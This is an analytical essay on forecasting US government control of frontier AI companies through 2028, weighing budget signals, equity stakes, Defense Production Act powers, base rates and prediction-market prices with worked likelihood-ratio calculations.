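The three companies that received the request had all told the government about unexpectedly fast progress in the relevant mathematics. Federal contracts do not explain why they were chosen, because Anthropic had lost its Pentagon agreement by then, and xAI, which had one, does not appear in the reports.

Public spending on skilled staff did make this control possible, but it came much earlier. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the staff and skills to test leading models and handle an encryption crisis. The government spent decades building that expertise for code-breaking, before any of these companies existed. No one could have used spending from so long ago to predict a pause in 2026.

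### Powers that need no appropriation

jhallard recounts that in February 2026 the Pentagon also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic change its terms. It is unclear how that would have worked. A priority order under the act might have let officials demand an existing version of Claude. But some of Claude's refusals come from its training, so a version without them would be a new product, and officials might not have been able to specify it well enough to order it. The supply-chain label was easier to impose because it didn't require Anthropic to make anything.

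jhallard, who spent several years in technical work at a frontier lab, imagines what would happen if the government won such a fight. The model it obtained would fall behind the frontier within a few months. Meanwhile senior researchers would leave the company, and investors would worry about further interference and lower its valuation. A company with tens of billions of dollars in computing commitments might then struggle to pay for them. The government would guarantee its loans, because a collapse would damage the whole industry, and would ask for seats on the board in return.

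In that scenario, the money comes after the first control and before the next. A forecaster who started from the loan guarantee would conclude that spending led to control, while one who started from the original order would conclude that control led to spending. The scenario is invented, and Anthropic has not followed it so far. Seven months after the label, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu.

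Budgets also give little warning of these controls because the government can impose them faster than it appropriates money. Hegseth's ultimatum gave Anthropic three days, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on the day it received the directive. The Pentagon requested funding for AI data centres in April 2026, but Congress had not appropriated any by December.

In the First World War, laws that authorised a takeover were a clearer warning than spending was. The laws behind the 2026 controls are less useful as warnings because they were already in force during years when officials left AI developers alone. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 and the purchasing act in 2018. A new law aimed at frontier AI would be more informative. The Cairo Review cites a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence,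 and interprets it as early contingency planning.

### Shares in AI companies

The Trump administration acquired shares or golden shares in about a dozen companies within a year, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. None of the stakes whose terms are known gives the administration control over a frontier model.

| Company | Status | Share | Rights | Public money beforehand |
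|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Agreed August 2025 | 9.9% | No board seat; votes with the board on most matters; option on another 5% if Intel gives up its foundry majority | Yes, grants promised under a 2022 law |
| U.S. Steel | Agreed June 2025 | Golden share | Veto over major decisions; one director | No |
| OpenAI | Reported offer, July 2026 | 5% | None specified | No, the shares would be a gift |
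| Other AI developers | Trump's remarks, June 2026 | Not specified | None specified | No |

An AI developer would have to accept a large grant or a foreign buyer before the government could gain a stake as it did at Intel or U.S. Steel.

Trump first discussed the idea publicly on 5 June 2026, when reporters asked about it. He said companies might provide stakes that "could be given to the American public". On 10 June he said he would soon invite "12 or 15 executives" to discuss it. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) dismisses the talk of a public dividend and describes the idea as a demand for payment from companies that want to avoid political attack. The Financial Times report of OpenAI's offer gives this reading some support, since it presented the 5 percent as a way to ease political pressure.

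At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would have been worth:

5% × $852 billion = $42.6 billion

That is more than 20,000 times the $2 million that the Pentagon is known to have committed to OpenAI. At the roughly $1.4 trillion valuation the company was reportedly seeking in September, the 5 percent would be worth $70 billion. This would be a large transfer from the company to the state, so an index of public spending would not include it.

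Neither side had announced a deal by early December 2026, and the milestones that the six companies accepted that month concern auditors and board committees, not shares. R Street fears that officials with a stake in an AI company could influence its models' answers, and cites how the government kept U.S. Steel's Illinois plant open. The officials' influence would depend on whether the stake carries a veto, as at U.S. Steel, or is passive, as at Intel.

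## Turning the figures into a forecast

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20 percent chance that the US government will reach level 3 control over a frontier company by the end of 2028. If Congress then funds the Pentagon's AI data centres, the historical cases would raise that estimate to between 22 and 38 percent. If Congress doesn't fund them, the estimate would fall to between 16 and 20 percent. The starting 20 percent is an assumption, and readers can rerun the calculation with their own.

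The procedure has five steps:

1. Write a question with a date, a level on the control scale and a rule for doubtful cases.
2. Choose a starting probability without using the spending signal.
3. Multiply the odds by the signal's likelihood ratio, or by the ratio for its absence.
4. Discount any signal that shares a cause with one already counted.
5. Publish a range, along with the starting probability and the ratios behind it.

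### The question

The worked example is a forecast of whether the US government will direct how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or a successor uses its computing capacity or develops its models, and the company will comply for at least 30 days. The forecast covers the period between 8 December 2026 and 31 December 2028.

A Defense Production Act order that displaced a company's own training runs would count, as would a veto that forced a company to keep building something it wanted to drop. A pause, a ban or a withdrawn release would not count, because those are level 2. Nor would a contract a company freely signed to sell its product. The evidence must be public by the end of March 2029, so the question would resolve as "no" if an order stayed secret.

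A forecasting question can be worded too strictly to be useful. *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, on the play-money betting site Manifold, turns Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government AGI project into testable conditions. At least 200 researchers must move to a secure location, the project must be mainly about national security, and it must include a trillion-dollar computing cluster. Because all the conditions must hold, a state-run project with a $300 billion cluster would count as a failed prediction.

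### The starting probability

*Will the US government control the first AGI?* gives a base rate from 27.5 important technologies invented between 1880 and 2023. The US government controlled 7.7 of them, or 28 percent. Control here means making at least half of the important decisions about a technology's development and deployment. The counts are fractional because several parties shared some inventions.

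That rate needs adjusting before it can serve as a forecast for 2028. The window of about two years is a reason to lower it. But level 3 can require less than half of the decisions, and the government needs to reach it at only one of several companies, which are both reasons to raise it.

The forecast also depends heavily on the comparison group. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, which describes a 2025 forecasting workshop, sorted 35 American innovations into five groups. Government-led projects produced 23 percent of the past AI developments, 40 percent of the general-purpose technologies and 78 percent of the megaprojects. Frontier AI arguably belongs in all three groups.

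The example therefore assumes 20 percent and also shows the results for 10 and 30 percent. A current market price would be a poor starting point because traders have already seen the Pentagon's request, so updating on it again would count it twice.

### The update

The signal is a law signed by 30 September 2027 that provides at least $7.4 billion for government-owned AI compute. This threshold is a quarter of the Pentagon's AI Arsenal request, in line with the coding rule for a jump in spending.

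The closest historical match is state-owned plant, which had a likelihood ratio of 1.1 when it had to come before control and 2.5 when it could arrive together with control. The absence of a signal is evidence too, and its ratio comes from the same error rates:

ratio for absence = (1 − hit rate) ÷ (1 − false positive rate)

low: (1 − 0.136) ÷ (1 − 0.125) ≈ 0.99

high: (1 − 0.318) ÷ (1 − 0.125) ≈ 0.78

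A 20 percent chance means odds of 0.25. With the money enacted and the high ratio, the calculation is:

new odds = 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625

new probability = 0.625 ÷ 1.625 ≈ 38%

| Assumed start | Enacted, ratio 1.1 | Enacted, ratio 2.5 | Not enacted, ratio 0.99 | Not enacted, ratio 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| 20% | 22% | 38% | 20% | 16% |
| 30% | 32% | 52% | 30% | 25% |

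The low-ratio columns deserve more weight because the higher ratio comes mostly from cases that gave no advance warning. If SpaceX's leased launch pads count as state-owned plant, that ratio drops to 0.8, and enacting the funding would lower the forecast from 20 to 17 percent.

Until the deadline, the forecast is an average of the forecasts for the two outcomes, weighted by the chance of each. Assuming also that Congress has a 10 percent chance of approving the money, a forecaster who started at 20 percent should now be at 19 or 20. A fair range to publish in December 2026 would be 10 to 30 percent. It would become 11 to 52 percent if the money were approved and 8 to 30 percent if it weren't. Those two ranges overlap so much that the vote would settle very little.

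### Signals that share a cause

Multiplying two likelihood ratios is only valid if the signals are independent once the outcome is known. The base-rate data show what can go wrong. Of the 27.5 technologies, 8 were very expensive, and the US government controlled 3 of those. Another split puts 15.5 of the technologies in the world wars or the Cold War, with about 5.4 under government control. As likelihood ratios:

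high cost: (3 ÷ 7.7) ÷ (5 ÷ 19.8) ≈ 1.5

war or cold war: (5.4 ÷ 7.7) ÷ (10.1 ÷ 19.8) ≈ 1.4

Applying both ratios would raise the 28 percent base rate to 45 percent. But governments undertake many of their most expensive projects because of a war or a rivalry, so applying both counts some of the same evidence twice. Using the cost ratio alone gives 37 percent, and the right answer is probably between 37 and 45 percent.

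For a second signal, a forecaster should ask how often it would appear once the first had:

ratio for B after A = P(B | A and control) ÷ P(B | A and no control)

Suppose China releases a model well ahead of the American ones and Congress then funds the Pentagon's data centres. Congress might well have done that whether or not officials later gave orders to OpenAI, so the likelihood ratio for the funding would be close to 1, and the forecaster should count only the Chinese model. Similarly, a new classified site and a larger Pentagon contract may both come from the same plan, so they should count as one signal.

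### What would probably move first

A jump in capability would probably come before any change in spending. Companies often discover what a model can do before they release it, and in 2026 officials restricted models and research without waiting for a budget. According to the Cairo Review, such a jump is most likely to prompt the state to intervene when the developer admits that general release is unsafe. The review also suggests that cloud companies may become informal regulators, since Amazon's cloud business reportedly raised the alarm about Fable 5. A forecaster should therefore watch developers' safety reports and any decision to withhold a model.

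However, the warning may be short, and it points to level 2 more clearly than to level 3. It is also hard to say in advance which capability would be enough. Barnett and Scher list the question of which dangerous capabilities a government would want to control alone as open for research. One workshop participant doubted that officials would notice an AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because its abilities might not stand out to them. Four participants thought such a system could arrive before the government had organised its own project.

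Military dependence on a model is a better guide to level 3. It develops over months, and a dispute over terms can reveal it. One measure is how long a command would need to replace its supplier. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and a longer deadline for another developer would suggest deeper dependence. Dependence could still lead only to an ordinary supply contract, as it has with SpaceX's rockets.

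War or a foreign breakthrough in AI could lead to government control sooner. Five of the eleven workshop participants thought legal compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI. The base-rate study found that the US government controlled 35 percent of technologies from the world wars and the Cold War, compared with 19 percent of those from other years. The study left out smaller wars because they threatened the country less, so the war with Iran would not count as the same signal.

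Loss of government visibility into AI companies is harder to use in a forecast, because outsiders rarely know what officials know. One public sign would be a company that stopped sharing models with federal testers. A workshop participant argued that the government is probably well aware of progress inside American companies, which would make it less likely to be taken completely by surprise.

Financial failure would come with more warning, since falling cash flow and rising debt appear in company accounts. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that the companies could collapse, despite having a great many users, if investors decide their returns will never be sufficient. The essay recommends public ownership in that case but doesn't predict it, and it also considers turning the companies into non-profits or university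 research centres. In a rescue, the government would probably take control when it provided the money, as happened at Rolls-Royce.

Bad news about control doesn't necessarily mean financial trouble. After the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a contract that tracked the company's expected value at its share offering fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion but recovered within a day or two, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*.

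Spending would probably come last, except in a planned military project. Even there, the most likely arrangement might not show up in the budget. The workshop gave a 14 percent chance to a government-led consortium of several laboratories, which one participant said might need coordination more than public money. Adding the 3 percent for legal compulsion gives 17 percent, so half of the workshop's total for a government-led project falls on arrangements that might come about without a large appropriation beforehand.

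### Spending signals worth watching

The thresholds below are judgements. A forecaster should fix them before looking at new figures.

| Signal | Threshold | Where to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted money for government-owned training compute | $7.4 billion in a signed law | Appropriations acts and their explanatory statements; any reconciliation law |
| One government's share of a developer's revenue | 10 percent | Share prospectuses and annual reports; for a private company, contract obligations divided by reported revenue |
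| Reserved capacity | First call on 10 percent of a developer's compute, or any compulsory priority order | Contract notices, hosting agreements at national laboratories, company filings |
| Classified sites | One site with 100,000 H100-equivalents for training, and at least 50 state staff able to train a model | Military construction requests, power and planning applications, job advertisements |
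| Shares with voting rights | Any veto or voting director, or 25 percent of the votes | Company charters and stock-exchange filings |

The revenue threshold is low because losing a tenth of sales would hurt a company that has already committed its future income to data centres. The classified site would need a little over twice the computing power of the El Capitan supercomputer. The staff requirement is based on the synthetic rubber programme, which had no engineers of its own.

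The threshold of 25 percent of votes comes from Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, which has unusually detailed definitions. A passive stake such as the one in Intel would not reach the threshold, whatever its value. Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that President Trump told TIME "I might. Maybe I could do that" about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. This remark doesn't count as a signal because it is neither a binding commitment nor a claim to voting rights.

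Of the five measures, revenue share and enacted funding for compute are the most useful for advance warning. Reserved capacity and voting shares are better evidence of control but may come too late to serve as a warning, because a compulsory priority order could itself be level 3 and a veto is already a form of control.

A spending threshold should also exclude state control, the event it is supposed to predict. Manifold's question *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"* counts any government investment of $10 billion or more in a single AI project. As of April 2026, seven traders put the chance at 42 percent by 2027 and 59 percent by 2028. But the question also resolves "yes" if a government nationalizes a laboratory worth more than $10 billion, so these probabilities combine spending with state control.

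### Existing forecasts and market prices

The workshop produced the most carefully documented forecast. Six professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy spent three hours estimating whether a government-led project would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. They assumed that someone in the United States would build one by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if officials decided when training started and stopped, and the government acquired the finished model.

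The average answer was 34 percent, with an average 90 percent interval of 11 to 61 percent. The professional forecasters averaged 28 percent and the policy specialists 40 percent. Besides the consortium and legal compulsion, participants gave 9 percent to a single private contractor, 4 percent to a government laboratory and 4 percent to a company nationalized partway through the work. Few participants changed their minds after discussion, and their first estimates closely predicted their last.

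Two questions are closer to the worked example. On Kalshi, an American exchange, traders bet real money on whether the government will take operational control of a private AI company or project before 2030. PredictMarketCap recorded a price of 37 percent on 18 March 2026, and Octagon AI gave 40 percent that June, when traders had exchanged only 419 contracts. Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* has the same end date as the worked example but covers ownership or control of a major laboratory.

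Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* counts a government power to overrule the board on major decisions as seizing control. Metaculus, where people make forecasts without trading, has a question on who will build the first AGI. CoinRithm's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* shows a later price for Manifold's broad question about soft nationalization.

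| Source | Wording | Date of copy | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, in Octagon AI | Government "takes operational control of any private AI company or project" before 2030 | June 2026 | 40% |
| Manifold | Government "assumes ownership or control" of a major AI laboratory before 2029 | September 2025 | 23% |
| Manifold | Government "takes functional control of Anthropic" by the end of 2027 | April 2026 | 14% |
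| Manifold | "Any frontier AI company, 'hard nationalization'" by 1 January 2030 | September 2025 | 47% |
| Manifold, in CoinRithm | "Any frontier AI company, 'soft nationalization'" by 1 January 2030 | June 2026 | 79% |
| Metaculus | Group that develops the first AGI will "be part of a government project" | October 2026 | 11% |

The Kalshi price and the 23 percent on Manifold can serve as a rough check on the assumed 20 percent. If the risk is the same in every month, they imply these chances for the 25 months of the worked example:

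Kalshi: 1 − 0.60^(25 ÷ 42) ≈ 26%

Manifold: 1 − 0.77^(25 ÷ 40) ≈ 15%

The two results fall on either side of 20 percent, but they support that figure only weakly because neither question uses the control scale and both prices come from small markets.

Differences in wording explain much of the spread in the table. In Manifold's broad question, soft nationalization requires controls from two of three groups: management, operations and finance. Compulsory security clearances for certain researchers would satisfy the operations group, and a golden share with a veto would satisfy the finance group. The question could therefore resolve as "yes" while the government was still at level 2, so the 79 percent figure is weak evidence about level 3. The question also covers any company that trains a sufficiently large model, which broadens even the hard nationalization outcome. In September 2025 Manifold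 traders gave OpenAI only a 21 percent chance of hard nationalization, less than half the chance they gave for any company.

Predictions of a takeover predate the 2026 disputes. In January 2025, Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized*, whose definition excludes ordinary military contracting, listed prices for related questions. Traders gave a 42 percent chance that a top American laboratory would be nationalized by 2030, and a 31 percent chance that OpenAI would be nationalized or subject to the Defense Production Act by the middle of that year.

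The Metaculus forecasts have hardly changed. In December 2024, 69 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* put the chance that a "nationalized organization" would develop it at 12 percent. The forecast on a similar question about a "government project" was 11 percent in October 2025 and again a year later, despite the Pentagon's request and several new controls. The number of forecasters on that question rose only from 94 to 97 over the year, so many of the estimates may be old.

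The median forecast for when a Manhattan or Apollo project for AGI will begin moved slightly. It was 22 November 2027 in October 2025, according to Anthony's *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (2020), and 19 February 2028 a year later.

Prices can react far more strongly to political statements. In June 2026, the odds of a government stake in OpenAI rose by 46 points to 64 percent after Trump, Senator Sanders and OpenAI's Sam Altman all spoke favourably of public ownership, according to Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence*. Government budgets had not changed. The standard wording in Orrery's *Will the US federal government take a stake in OpenAI?* counts any direct equity by the end of 2026, with or without voting rights, so a gift of passive shares would resolve the question as yes. Meanwhile, the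 odds that the government would nationalize SpaceX, which owns xAI, by January 2027 fell from about 11 percent in August 2025 to about 4 percent in July 2026, according to an article on Webull.

### Secret budgets, new labels and forecasts that change behaviour

A forecaster who finds no money for government-owned compute can't be sure there is none. If a quarter of such programmes were secret, the high-end ratio for absence would move from 0.78 to 0.84, and a 20 percent forecast would fall to 17 percent instead of 16. The more a government can hide, the less a forecaster should conclude from finding no public funding, but this secrecy doesn't weaken the evidence from an appropriation that is public.

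Budget labels can overstate or understate AI spending. A department can add drones to its AI total, or bring back a rejected data-centre plan under a name such as "network modernisation". A forecaster can guard against this by listing in advance what the money must buy and who must own it, then checking each year's budget documents for those features under any title. When a department redefines a category, the forecaster should recalculate the previous year's figure using the new definition or treat the change in spending as unknown.

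Forecasts can also affect what they predict. The workshop's organisers warn that overconfident claims about a coming American project could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy" if other countries responded by starting their own projects, setting off an arms race. Companies might react too, since one workshop rationale was that developers could accept government contracts voluntarily because they feared harsher measures later. A widely believed forecast of compulsion could then make compulsion unnecessary, and the worked question would resolve as "no" even though officials had gained influence.

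Influencing opinion also takes less money when a market has few participants. Only four people had traded on whether the government would seize Anthropic, so one determined trader could probably move the price and produce a headline. A published forecast should give the number of traders beside any market price it cites. It should also list the events that would raise or lower its estimate, so that officials and companies can respond to the reasons as well as the estimate.
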